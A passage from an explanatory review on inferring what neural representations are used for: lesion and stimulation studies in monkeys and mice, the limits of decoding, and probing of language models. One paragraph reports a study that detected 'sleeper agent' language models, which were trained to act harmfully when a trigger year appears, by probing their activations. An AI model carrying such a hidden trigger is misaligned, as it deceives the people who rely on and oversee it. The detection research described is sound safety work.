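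The researchers measured choice probability, the probability that a cell responds more strongly on a trial with one choice than on a trial with the other when the stimulus is identical. A value of 0.5 means the cell's response is unrelated to the choice. They then silenced part of each area with muscimol, a drug that stops cell bodies from firing but spares the nerve fibres passing through.

| | MT | LIP |
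|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Silencing LIP had a smaller effect than silencing the other area, even though LIP cells were more closely related to the choice. It did not significantly bias the monkeys towards either target or make them rely more on early or late motion. Electrodes confirmed that the drug had stopped the cells from firing. In a separate task, where the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced LIP 8.9% less often.

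Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's decision signals may come from feedback or emerge through extensive training. Meshulam and colleagues cite several studies in which silencing other regions with decision signals also had little effect on behaviour.

### Why silencing can miss an area that matters

If an animal performs normally while an area is silenced, it can do the task without that area, but it may still use the area when it is available. Suppose areas X and Y both signal rightward motion with +1 and leftward motion with −1, and both carry identical noise with a standard deviation of 1. The animal chooses "right" whenever the signal it relies on is above zero.

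| The animal relies on | Correct normally | Correct when X is set to 0 | "Right" choices after adding 1 to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 84% | 50% | 74% |
| X + Y | 84% | 84% | 62% |
| Y | 84% | 84% | 50% |

If brain area Y can supply everything that area X does, silencing X can't distinguish an animal that relies on both areas from one that ignores X, but stimulating X can.

Animals can also adjust after neurons are silenced. The monkeys with small MT lesions regained their original thresholds within a week of daily practice. When Newsome and colleagues destroyed MT completely on one side, the deficit shrank but never fully disappeared, so pathways outside MT must have taken over some of its function.

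Fetsch, Odean and colleagues observed much faster adjustment in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018). They used a virus to give MT cells in two monkeys a light-sensitive protein, so that red light suppressed small clusters of cells with the same preferred direction. When the light reduced firing by more than 45%, the monkeys' choices shifted away from that direction by the equivalent of 2.1% correlated dots. Equally large natural dips in firing on trials without light were associated with a much smaller shift. But the effect of the light faded over tens of minutes. It was also largely absent when the motion and the suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds, which suggests that the monkeys could compensate within a single trial.

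Trials with and without light came in random order, so a general change in the monkeys' willingness to choose one direction would have affected both kinds equally. A better explanation for the fading is that later areas gave less weight to the suppressed cells, as Fetsch and colleagues also interpret it.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, looked for the same phenomenon in LIP. They first mapped the cells that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, then silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged motion, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, the monkeys were right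 on about 60% of early trials when the target opposite the silenced LIP was correct, and on 80–100% when the other target was.

In most sessions the bias had almost disappeared after 500 trials, and in the three monkeys given muscimol it also weakened from one session to the next. Recordings showed that the neurons were still silent. At the end of a session, two of the monkeys still preferred treats on the unaffected side, so they had compensated only in the trained task. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity".

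This may partly explain the earlier null result. Katz and colleagues' sessions had a median of 409 trials, so a fading bias would be diluted in the average. However, they also checked performance throughout each session, and in 13 sessions while the drug was still flowing in, and found no sign of a temporary effect. In six further sessions they put both targets on the same side, which should have made it harder for the other hemisphere to take over, and again found no clear effect. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier study silenced only a fraction of the relevant cells. They also suggest that the very noticeable moving elements in its display discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence over time. Katz and colleagues also saw no impairment with the standard moving dots, but they tried this only twice.

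The two studies differ less on whether silencing LIP reduces sensitivity to the stimulus than on whether it biases choices. Jeurissen and colleagues found no consistent loss of sensitivity, and they compare the bias to what happens when one option seems more likely or more valuable. Their result is good evidence that LIP influences decisions, but weaker evidence that the brain relies on LIP to accumulate evidence. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere can hardly settle whether the brain does, because LIP in the other hemisphere also carries the evidence for both options. The recovery also has a simple possible explanation. Muscimol acts throughout a session, so a later area could cancel a constant bias by changing its threshold, without using another source of evidence.

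### From areas to features of activity

Silencing an area removes everything its cells signal. Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues (2022), in *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, studied the anterior lateral motor cortex in mice that felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited, and then licked left or right. Mice need this area for this kind of task. Linear decoders applied to its activity could recover the pole's position, the mouse's choice and whether it received a reward.

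The researchers found one weighted sum of activity that followed the pole's position and another, almost at right angles to it, that followed the coming lick. When a mouse made a mistake, the first sum still matched the pole, while the second matched the wrong lick. The second sum, but not the first, also predicted the mouse's reaction time and the direction of any early lick. The first sum could still matter at an earlier stage, by helping to set the second. But showing that the mouse needs the area doesn't show that it uses every variable an experimenter can decode there.

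An area may also be essential only because it keeps the animal attentive. Panzeri and colleagues call such areas "permissive". They call an area "instructive" if it provides the information that the animal uses to choose.

Silencing neurons can provide more specific evidence when a theory predicts exactly what should go wrong. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* tests whether the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that controls eye movements, ends a decision once there is enough evidence. If it does, silencing it on one side should make a monkey require more evidence before choosing the affected target. The paper reports that the amount required, estimated from choices and reaction times, rose by 31.9%.

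Panzeri and colleagues propose testing whether an animal uses a feature of neural activity by controlling the feature's value. The experimenter first records natural responses and fits a decoder to them. The experimenter then imposes patterns in which the feature takes different values, and checks whether the animal's choice matches the stimulus decoded from each pattern. The share of matches is the interventional version of intersection information.

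In the earlier example of an animal that moves left for green and right for blue, two neurons fire about 40 milliseconds after a green stimulus and 50 after a blue one. The decoder answers "green" if the two times add up to less than 90. The experimenter might impose these eight patterns:

| Imposed spike times (ms) | Decoder | Animal using the difference | Animal using the first neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
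| 40 and 44 | Green | Green | Green |
| 44 and 40 | Green | Blue | Green |
| 46 and 50 | Blue | Green | Blue |
| 50 and 46 | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| 38 and 48 | Green | Green | Green |
| 48 and 38 | Green | Blue | Blue |
| 42 and 52 | Blue | Green | Green |
| 52 and 42 | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Matches with decoder | | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

An animal that used the sum would match the decoder on all eight. The patterns also show what each animal relies on. For example, only an animal that ignores the second neuron would choose green for both "44 and 40" and "42 and 52".

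The score depends on which patterns the experimenter picks, so Panzeri and colleagues would weight each pattern by how often it occurs naturally. Over the full natural range, the animal that uses only the first neuron would agree with the decoder 87% of the time instead of 75%. The animal that uses the difference would still agree only half the time.

A study by O'Connor and colleagues (2013) comes close to this design. Mice located a pole with their whiskers, and both the rate and the timing of spikes in the somatosensory cortex carried information about the pole and the mouse's choice. The researchers then used light to make cortical cells fire while the mice moved their whiskers. The mice reported a pole that wasn't there, and timing the stimulation precisely to the whisker movements did not make the illusion more frequent. This suggests that the mice relied on firing rate for this task.

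The corresponding test for rats that distinguish textures would be harder because neighbouring cells responded to the textures with different spike timing, and a flash that made them all fire together would erase those differences. If the rats' choices then did not change, this would not be evidence against the rats using spike timing.

Stimulation can also test whether later areas use a combination of features. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* tested this with a transparent rotating cylinder made of dots. The cylinder's front and back surfaces move in opposite directions, so the direction of rotation depends on which motion is nearer. Stimulating cells that prefer one motion at one depth should change the perceived rotation only if later areas use their activity as a joint signal of motion and depth. The paper concludes that these cells have a causal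 role in the judgement.

### Unnatural patterns and unintended effects

Weighting can correct only for features the experimenter measures. Jazayeri and Afraz use the term "intrinsic manifold" for the set of response patterns that occur during a task. Stimulation often pushes activity off this manifold, into patterns the brain never produces by itself.

In the earlier example of V1 and V2, raising one cell's rate and lowering the other's by the same amount left their sum unchanged. If two cells naturally rise and fall together and an animal relies on their sum, an experimenter who makes these opposite changes will see no effect on the animal's choices. With many neurons, random changes will mostly miss the natural patterns. If the natural patterns of 1,000 neurons fill a flat, 10-dimensional part of the space of possible firing rates, on average only 10/1,000, or 1%, of the squared size of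 a random change lies within that part.

A null result is therefore more informative if the imposed pattern is natural. It then suggests that the correlation with behaviour is a by-product, or that the experimenter must also change the activity of other neurons. If the pattern is unnatural, the area may still be essential despite a null result. Jazayeri and Afraz discuss an experiment in which silencing the premotor cortex in one hemisphere of a mouse did not disrupt the activity that distinguished between upcoming movements. Silencing both hemispheres did disrupt it, even after the researchers accounted for the total amount of tissue silenced. Each hemisphere could apparently support the other.

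Positive results can mislead too. People report unfamiliar flashes of light when experimenters stimulate their visual cortex, and strong stimulation of V1 makes animals look towards the corresponding place. The signal clearly reaches later areas, but this doesn't show that those areas process it like a natural signal. When researchers stimulated single light receptors in the human eye, some people saw colours they had never seen before. Researchers who alter a language model's internal activity also have to consider whether the altered patterns would ever occur normally.

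MT is unusually well suited to stimulation because neighbouring cells respond most strongly to the same direction of motion, so raising their activity together resembles the effect of stronger motion in that direction. Fetsch and colleagues report that stimulating MT also changes decision speed and confidence, much as a real change in the motion would.

Stimulation may also affect cells the experimenter did not intend to change. A current can excite fibres that merely pass by the electrode, send spikes backwards into areas that project to the site, and suppress some nearby cells. This is why the experiments on LIP remain hard to reconcile. An earlier study found that stimulating LIP slightly biased choices towards the target the cells represented, as expected if the animal used LIP together with other areas. Katz and colleagues reply that the current could have acted through connected areas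 instead.

Even stimulation that reaches only the intended cells changes activity downstream, and the behaviour may depend on any of those changes. Targeting a specific connection can narrow the possibilities. Jazayeri and Afraz describe a study in which rats judged sounds. Altering activity throughout the auditory cortex made the rats' performance generally worse, while altering only the cells that project to the striatum, a structure involved in choosing actions, biased their choices in the direction that the cells' preferred frequencies predicted.

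### What the brain could use and what it does use

Researchers have trained animals to respond to artificial stimulation itself, to test how few neurons or spikes an animal can detect and whether it can distinguish patterns that differ only in timing. Panzeri and colleagues regard this as a powerful way to find out what the readout can do. Success in these experiments doesn't show that an animal uses the same activity to judge a natural stimulus, because the rewards may have taught it to use a signal it would otherwise ignore.

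An animal may also use some of the relevant cells more than others. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* describes stimulation at 102 sites while monkeys judged the direction of motion. The size of the effect on their judgments depended on how strongly the cells at a site were tuned to depth, although the monkeys only had to report direction. Selectivity for direction alone therefore did not determine how much a group of cells contributed to the judgments.

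Combining recording with intervention can also separate different sources of a correlation. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* examines local field potentials in MT or V4 of four monkeys. These are slow voltage changes that reflect activity in the surrounding tissue. The researchers measured how well these signals predicted the monkeys' choices before and after silencing the local neurons, and used the comparison to distinguish causal from noncausal components. If a signal still predicts the choice when the local neurons can't fire, their spikes can't be its source, and input from other areas becomes a more likely explanation.

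## Information that is used but hard to decode

Most warnings about decoding, like the one in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), concern information that an experimenter can decode but later computations may not use. The opposite mistake is to treat a weak or failed decoding result as a sign that the information is absent or unimportant.

A decoder's failure is stronger evidence that information is absent when the decoder was more likely to succeed if the information was there. Suppose an experimenter starts with a 50% probability that a brain area carries some variable, and the decoder wrongly reports the variable in 5% of areas that don't carry it. A failure lowers the probability to 5% if the decoder would detect the variable in 95% of the areas that do carry it, but only to 49% if it would detect the variable in 10% of them. A more flexible decoder may still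 succeed where a linear one fails, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats success with some decoder and success with a stated class of decoder as separate claims.

### Face identity that fMRI missed

The temporal cortex of macaques contains several small patches of cells that respond more to faces than to other objects. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI*, compared what decoders could recover from these patches using spikes and using fMRI. With fMRI, they could decode the angle of a face from every patch but not whose face it was, even though the spikes of neurons in the anterior patches carried identity very strongly. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, reports that the monkeys saw five men from five angles, and that four monkeys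 had electrodes and five had fMRI scans, but only one had both.

*Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (Dubois, 2013) describes an earlier version with four men and two scanned monkeys. A linear decoder identified the men almost perfectly from 159 neurons in AM, the most anterior patch. An fMRI decoder did no better than chance there, even though the voxels were only 1 millimetre on each side.

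The failure is most puzzling in a patch called AL, where the neurons carry both identity and viewpoint, but the fMRI decoder recovered only viewpoint from the same voxels and scans. Its viewpoint errors even tended to match the spike decoder's, such as confusing left and right profiles, so poor scans can't explain the missing identity. Sparseness can't explain it either, because responses to identity in AL were slightly less sparse than responses to viewpoint. The arrangement of the cells did differ between the two variables. AL neurons within a millimetre of each other tended to prefer the same viewpoints, but Dubois found no sign that they preferred the same people.

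The signal from a voxel depends on how neurons with the same preference are grouped. Suppose a voxel contains 10,000 neurons, and each fires either one spike more or one spike fewer for person A than for person B. If all the neurons have the same preference, the voxel's total differs by 10,000 spikes. If they form clumps of 100 cells with the same preference, and each clump's preference is random, the typical difference is 1,000. If every cell's preference is random, it is 100, or 1% of the maximum. Electrode recordings would show the individual neurons to be equally selective in all three cases. Small leftover biases like these are one proposed source of orientation decoding in V1, but they were apparently too small for decoding face identity.

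Clustering explains the result in AL better than the one in AM. Neighbouring AM neurons had only weakly similar preferences for both viewpoint and identity, yet fMRI recovered viewpoint there and not identity, so something else probably contributed. Most of the spikes also came from different monkeys than the scans. Dubois partly addressed this with 28 AM neurons from one of the scanned monkeys, and those neurons did carry information about identity.

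*Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports that fMRI can distinguish individual faces in a human face area, so the failure is not a general limit of the method. Tsantani and colleagues (2020) found that two human face areas distinguish between people, although in one of them the differences mainly followed low-level properties of the images. The monkey study had a similar problem because one man's photographs were noticeably brighter than the others'. Dubois attributes the good classification of that man in the less anterior patches to such differences.

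These experiments show that information can be present when a decoder fails, but not that the monkeys used it, because the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a spot. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, dispute a later claim that recordings from monkey face cells had "cracked the code" for recognising individuals. In *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces*, injecting muscimol into the middle face patch of two monkeys changed how they looked at faces. The patch therefore affects behaviour, but the experiment did not test whether the monkeys could tell individuals apart.

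### A feature that a network uses but barely shows

Use is easier to establish in an artificial network, because the experimenter chooses the task and can change any unit. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to match a single input, an easy, linear feature. The other had to indicate whether the sum of four different inputs was odd, a hard, nonlinear feature. The trained networks computed both features perfectly on held-out lists.

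The researchers then examined the penultimate layer, from which each output takes a weighted sum. They used an encoding model to measure how much of the variance in the layer's activity each feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the results for neuroscientists, reports over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. Variance is a squared quantity, so a tenfold difference means that the hard feature shifts the activity about a third as far as the easy one (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). The output can compensate with larger weights.

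To check that the network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues calculated, for each feature, the difference between the average activity when it was present and when it was absent. Adding or subtracting enough of this difference flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test item. Answers about the other feature changed only when the researchers made extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction. Answers about the hard feature flipped with smaller changes than answers about the easy one, as the hard feature's smaller variance would suggest.

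An experimenter who already suspected that the network computed the hard feature could decode it with a weighted sum, as the network's own output does. The risk is greater with methods that treat variance as a measure of importance:

- **Principal component analysis.** The two directions with the most variance split the activity into two clusters that match the easy feature and reveal almost nothing about the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly but guessed at the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better than chance.
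- **Regression.** A rival model that computed only the easy feature would explain about ten-elevenths of the variance that the two features explain together. It would look like a good model of the network, although it could not do half of the task.
- **Similarity comparisons.** In representational similarity analysis, researchers list the distances between a system's responses to every pair of inputs, then correlate the lists from two systems. By this measure, a network that computes both features looks very similar to one that computes only the easy feature and very different from one that computes only the hard feature.

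Single units can mislead in the same way. Even in units that carried information about the hard feature, the easy feature usually explained more of the activity. A neuroscientist who labelled each cell by what drives it most would assign most of them to the easy feature.

The easy feature also illustrates the more familiar mistake of assuming that decodable information is used. A linear decoder could recover this feature with at least 98% accuracy from the penultimate layer of an untrained network, which had not yet learned to use it for any task.

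### Why the hard feature explains so little variance

One cause is the order of learning. Networks usually learn simple features first, and these keep an advantage. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. When they trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more.

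The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. Take a network that must respond when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on. It can do this with either of these pairs of hidden units:

| X, Y | Network 1: "at least one", "both" | Network 2: "only X", "only Y" | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
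| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network 1 subtracts its second hidden unit from its first, and Network 2 adds its two hidden units. Their outputs are identical, but Network 1's hidden units respond identically to "only X" and "only Y", while Network 2's respond identically to "neither" and "both". No formula can therefore convert one network's hidden activity into the other's. The pair of inputs with identical responses in each network has the most different responses in the other, and the remaining four pairs are equally far apart in both. The rank correlation between the two lists of distances is −1, so the networks would look like opposites in a similarity analysis.

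Information that is used but hard to decode affects how neuroscientists judge their models. They often treat the accuracy with which one animal's neural activity predicts another's as the best any model could achieve. In *Representation biases*, networks trained on several hard features matched each other less well than they matched networks trained on several easy features. A model could therefore reach this supposed limit without being able to perform the task.

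The network could compute the hard feature, whether the sum of four inputs was odd, in different ways. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by all 16 patterns of those inputs, not just by the feature itself. The hard feature still explained less variance than the easy one when the network had learned both together. When the network had learned the hard feature first, the two explained about the same amount, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more. But this analysis requires knowing in advance which inputs matter, and neuroscientists rarely know that.

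Features that were rarer in the training data explained less variance, so complexity is not the only influence. The effect of complexity can also reverse. The ResNet, an image-recognition network, represented the shape of a single object more strongly than its colour, although it had learned colour first. The experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, so they don't show which features a brain would represent weakly.

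### Computing with hidden numbers

In these networks, a weighted sum could still recover the hard feature. *Representation biases* also discusses a more extreme possibility, homomorphic encryption, a set of methods for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version needs only the digits 0 to 9 and addition modulo 10, which keeps just the last digit of a sum. To hide each number, add a random digit, called a key:

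| | First number | Second number | Sum (modulo 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Random key | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Hidden value | 1 | 9 | 0 |

A machine receives only the encrypted digits 1 and 9 and adds them modulo 10 to get 0. The key holder adds the two keys, also modulo 10, to get 3, and subtracts that from 0 to get −3, which is 7 modulo 10. The machine has added 3 and 4 without handling either number or their sum, 7, in readable form.

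No decoder that sees only the hidden values can beat chance. If *m* is the true number, *k* the key and *h* the hidden value, then

*P*(*h* | *m*) = *P*(*k* = *h* − *m*) = 1/10

for every *m*, so the mutual information between *m* and *h* is zero. More data or a more flexible decoder would not help. But an experimenter who changed the hidden 1 to a 2 would see the final answer change from 7 to 8. An intervention can thus reveal that a computation depends on activity from which nobody can decode anything.

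The result holds only if each number gets a fresh random key and the decoder has no access to the keys. If the key were always 8, a hidden 1 would always mean 3, and a decoder could learn all ten pairings from labelled examples. A decoder that had the keys could compute each number from its hidden value and key.

The toy version works for addition but not for multiplication, where the correction would depend on the true numbers as well as the keys. Real schemes for fully homomorphic encryption allow any combination of additions and multiplications. They also hide information differently, in that the encrypted values preserve it but extracting it without the key is impractical.

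### How far the extreme case applies

The encrypted calculation proves that a system can compute reliably with features it does not hold in any simple format, but it is poor evidence that brains or trained networks do so. Lampinen and colleagues note that such computation is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that constraints like this may push learning systems towards simpler formats. A brain that used the toy scheme would also need to supply fresh keys and deliver them intact to wherever it needed the answer.

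Noise is another constraint. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that two-layer linear networks can compute different functions with similar internal activity, or the same function with different activity. But networks that tolerate random errors in their weights have much less freedom and must use task-specific representations. For example, if one weight multiplies the input by *a* and a second multiplies the result by 1/*a*, the output is the same for any *a*. But small random errors of equal size in both weights produce an output error whose variance is proportional to *a*² + 1/*a*². This is 2 when *a* is 1 and about 100 when *a* is 10, so unreliable weights restrict the network's internal scale. Synapses are unreliable too, which makes very elaborate codes less plausible in brains.

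Less extreme versions are much more plausible. In the earlier example, the rule determines which button a monkey must press for a cat and which for a dog. One neuron signals the animal and another signals the rule. Together they determine the correct button, but if all four combinations are equally common, a decoder that reads only one of them does no better than chance. This is the toy scheme with two digits instead of ten. Experimenters record only some of the cells in most areas, so they may often record just one neuron of such a pair.

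In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the features that representational analyses find most easily do affect the output, and two networks that look alike because they share an easy feature do share part of their computation. Such analyses are therefore still informative, but they may not give a complete account. The researchers warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the strongest signals because they are the easiest to see.

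A better measure of similarity would probably not solve this. Cosine distance, which depends less on variance, gave similar results. Ignoring variance altogether would weight noise as heavily as signal, since at most two directions in the penultimate layer can affect the two outputs. Interventions provide stronger evidence, but researchers usually use the same biased analyses to choose what to change. A strong change to one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of another and make the first look like the only cause.

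They recommend describing the system's behaviour as fully as possible and checking whether the known features account for all of it. In their small networks, this would show that a feature was missing, because the easy feature cannot explain the correct answers about the hard one. An animal's behaviour is much harder to describe completely.

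## What probes of language models show

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-14B, for example, has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads a token's vector and adds something to it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it, the vector after layer *k* is

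*h*ₖ = *h*ₖ₋₁ + *A*ₖ + *M*ₖ

where *A*ₖ comes from the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and *M*ₖ comes from a small network that works on one token at a time. Researchers call this shared vector the residual stream and the numbers in it activations. Because each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

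A decoder trained on these activations is called a probe. To test whether a layer carries parts of speech, for example, a researcher runs the model on sentences with each word labeled "noun", "verb" and so on, and records each word's vector at that layer. The researcher then trains a decoder, usually a linear one, to predict the labels from the vectors, and scores it on held-out sentences. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) sees the separation between the probe and the model as a main limitation of the method. The model learned to predict text and the probe learned to predict parts of speech, so the probe's score doesn't show whether parts of speech affect the model's predictions.

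### Choosing a probe to suit the question

Neuroscientists had been fitting decoders for over a decade when researchers began to probe artificial networks. In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) drew on that experience to argue that researchers should state their question before choosing a probe. The question determines whether to decode a property from the activations or predict the activations from the property, and how flexible the probe may be.

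| Question | Suitable probe |
|---|---|
| Can anything predict the property from the activations? | A decoder of any complexity |
| Which of two sets of properties matches the activations better? | An encoding model |
| Which activations should an experimenter change? | Either kind |
| Could later layers easily extract the property? | A decoder that resembles their readout |
| How do the activations arrange the property? | Either kind, in the simplest form that works |

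A probe can serve as an alarm as long as its signal stays reliable, even if the model itself doesn't use the direction being probed. Barez and colleagues describe a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, then measured how far new activations lay along that direction. This separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, although the examples used to find the direction contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

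It is harder to tell whether later layers can use the information. Many researchers test this with a linear probe, for the same reason neuroscientists do. Ivanova and colleagues object that most of the steps between layers are nonlinear, so a linear probe doesn't accurately model them. They are right about a layer as a whole, but its attention heads and small networks both begin by taking weighted sums of the vector (after a rescaling step), and a linear probe resembles that first operation.

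Ivanova and colleagues extend the argument about the retina to networks, noting that a flexible enough probe can decode from an early layer anything it can decode from a later one. In a transformer, this is true of all the tokens' vectors together, but not of a single token's vector. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in "river bank" and "savings bank", and attention later adds information from the neighbouring word. If a probe's score on one token rises from layer to layer, the vector may have gained information, or information it already held may have become easier for the probe to decode.

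### Control tasks

In 2019 the most popular probes were small neural networks, which raised the suspicion that a probe could learn a task by itself. The word "the" is always an article, so a probe that can recognise individual words could simply memorise a part of speech for each. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 parts of speech as the real task and with roughly the same frequencies. Each word kept its tag wherever it occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined

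selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it on ELMo, a language model that predates transformers' dominance.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real parts of speech, but more than 20 points more accurate on random tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's representations were organised by part of speech. Cutting the network's hidden units from 1,000 to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real task, so most of its capacity was unnecessary there. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random tags, which is less surprising given Cover's theorem and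 because a few very common words make up much of any text.

The extra flexibility also caused some errors. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the large network often labelled "Systems" a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network detected the final "s" and the proper name separately and combined them itself.

Selectivity was higher on ELMo's second layer than on its first (31.4 against 26.0), even though linear probes were slightly less accurate there (96.6% against 97.2%). Several groups had concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Probes on an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input reached 96.3%, with a selectivity of only 20.6. By accuracy alone, then, the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest instead that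 word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, so probes there must rely more on something that ELMo learned.

Selectivity can be low because the probe memorises well or because the model's activations make words easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model to do the task. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe tested, but other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone.

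Belinkov adds that the method suits properties of single words and is harder to apply to whole sentences, where there is no obvious unit to memorise. Researchers can still design a control for a specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted. Activations from early steps worked more often than later ones, so a probe could have done well by detecting only the step. One control shuffled the real labels among activations from the same step. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes had therefore learned more than the step, but the control could not rule out another shortcut that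 varied within steps.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that control tasks test whether a probe's positive result is trustworthy. They can't show whether a negative result is informative, and the paper derives a separate threshold for that.

Voita and Titov proposed a different measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). It is the length of the shortest message that would convey all the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message must include a description of the probe and corrections for its mistakes. Suppose half of 1,000 words are nouns, so that sending the labels directly takes 1,000 bits. If a simple probe takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, the corrections take about 286 bits, for a total of 386. A complex probe that takes 600 bits to describe and is right 99% of the time needs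 only 81 bits of corrections, but the total is 681. The simple probe scores better despite its lower accuracy. The measure shows how easily a property can be extracted, not just whether it can be, but it still doesn't show whether the model extracts it.

### Predicting activations from properties

Part of speech and word identity are correlated, so a probe for one can succeed by detecting the other. An encoding model can help separate them because it can use both to predict the activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) call this an encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* and apply it to BERT, a text model, and to three versions of the speech model wav2vec2: the original, one tuned to transcribe speech and one tuned to identify speakers.

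The researchers used five sets of properties: measurements of the sound, probabilities for each speech sound, the speaker's identity, the grammar of the sentence, and a standard vector for each word's meaning. They fitted a linear regression to predict each layer's activations from these properties, using about 230,000 short slices of audiobook recordings for the speech models and 180,000 tokens for BERT. They then removed one set, refitted the regression and measured how much less of the variance in held-out activations it explained. The drop is what that set contributes beyond the other four.

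Decoding alone could not have supported such comparisons. A decoding probe on the original wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at its best layer and the speech sound with 70.3%. Because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers, these accuracies don't show that the model mainly represents speakers. In the encoding analysis, removing the speaker's identity mattered less at every layer than removing either the sound measurements or the speech sounds.

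The two methods gave very different results for the version tuned to identify speakers. In its top layers, removing speaker identity left nearly all of the variance unexplained, while removing the sound measurements or the speech sounds made almost no difference. A decoding probe could still identify speech sounds from those layers with some success. A decoding probe could also identify speakers from the top layers of the transcription model, where speaker identity contributed very little to the activations.

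Shen and colleagues addressed the problem of correlated properties by removing grammar and word vectors separately from their regression. In BERT and both speech models they tested, removing the word vectors increased the unexplained variance more than removing grammar did. But removing grammar also increased it while the word vectors were still in the regression, so word meaning, at least as far as their word vectors capture it, doesn't fully account for the grammatical information in the activations.

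An encoding probe handles correlated properties better than a decoding probe does, provided that the researcher can list the properties and that they don't always vary together. Even then, removing one property at a time can make important properties seem unimportant. Suppose two properties have a correlation of 0.9 and an activation is their sum. Removing either one from the probe leaves only 5% of the variance unexplained, because the other accounts for most of the same variance, while removing both leaves 100% unexplained. Shen and colleagues therefore also removed sets of properties two at a time.

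The number of dimensions in each set also affects its measured contribution. The word vectors had 100 dimensions and the sound measurements only 25. When the researchers compressed the word vectors to 25 dimensions, the vectors kept only about 57% of their contribution to wav2vec2. It is therefore safer to compare one property across models than to rank different properties within a model. A network can also depend on a feature that explains only about 5% of its activity, so a small share of variance does not mean that the model ignores a property. Shen and colleagues also stress that the method is observational, like any decoder.

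### Brains and language models as objects of decoding

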